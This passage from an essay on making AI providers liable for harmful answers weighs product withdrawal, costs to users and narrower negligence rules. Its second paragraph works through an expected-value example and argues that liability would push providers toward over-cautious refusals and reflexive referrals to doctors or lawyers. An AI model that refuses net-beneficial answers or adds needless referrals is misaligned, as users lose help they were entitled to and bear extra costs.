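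Companies might also withdraw their products. Anthropic's terms state that it would not offer its services without its limits on liability, but that clause protects the company, so it is not strong evidence of what Anthropic would do. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to European consumers without the $100 limit, although it has not had to compensate large numbers of them. In Britain, some people predicted that payment firms would leave the market, but the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence that any did. Small AI companies would have more reason to leave than large ones, since a few expensive claims could bankrupt them.

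Over-cautious answers may be the most serious drawback of making providers pay for losses. Suppose an answer saves a user five minutes, worth $1.67 at $20 an hour, and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $100 loss. The expected loss is 50 cents, so the user is better off with the answer. But a provider that earned two cents from the answer and had to pay for the loss would do better to refuse. It could charge more for risky questions, but it often wouldn't know which ones were risky. It might instead tell everyone to see a doctor or a lawyer, and the users would pay for those appointments.

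Courts could avoid some of this with a narrower rule that makes a provider pay only if it failed to take a cheap precaution, such as correcting a dangerous mistake that users had reported or checking a drug dose against an official list. A provider that took these precautions could answer without much fear of being sued. But some people would get no compensation for serious losses, and judges would have to decide which precautions were cheap enough to expect. That is difficult when the technology changes every few months and the company knows far more about it than the court does.
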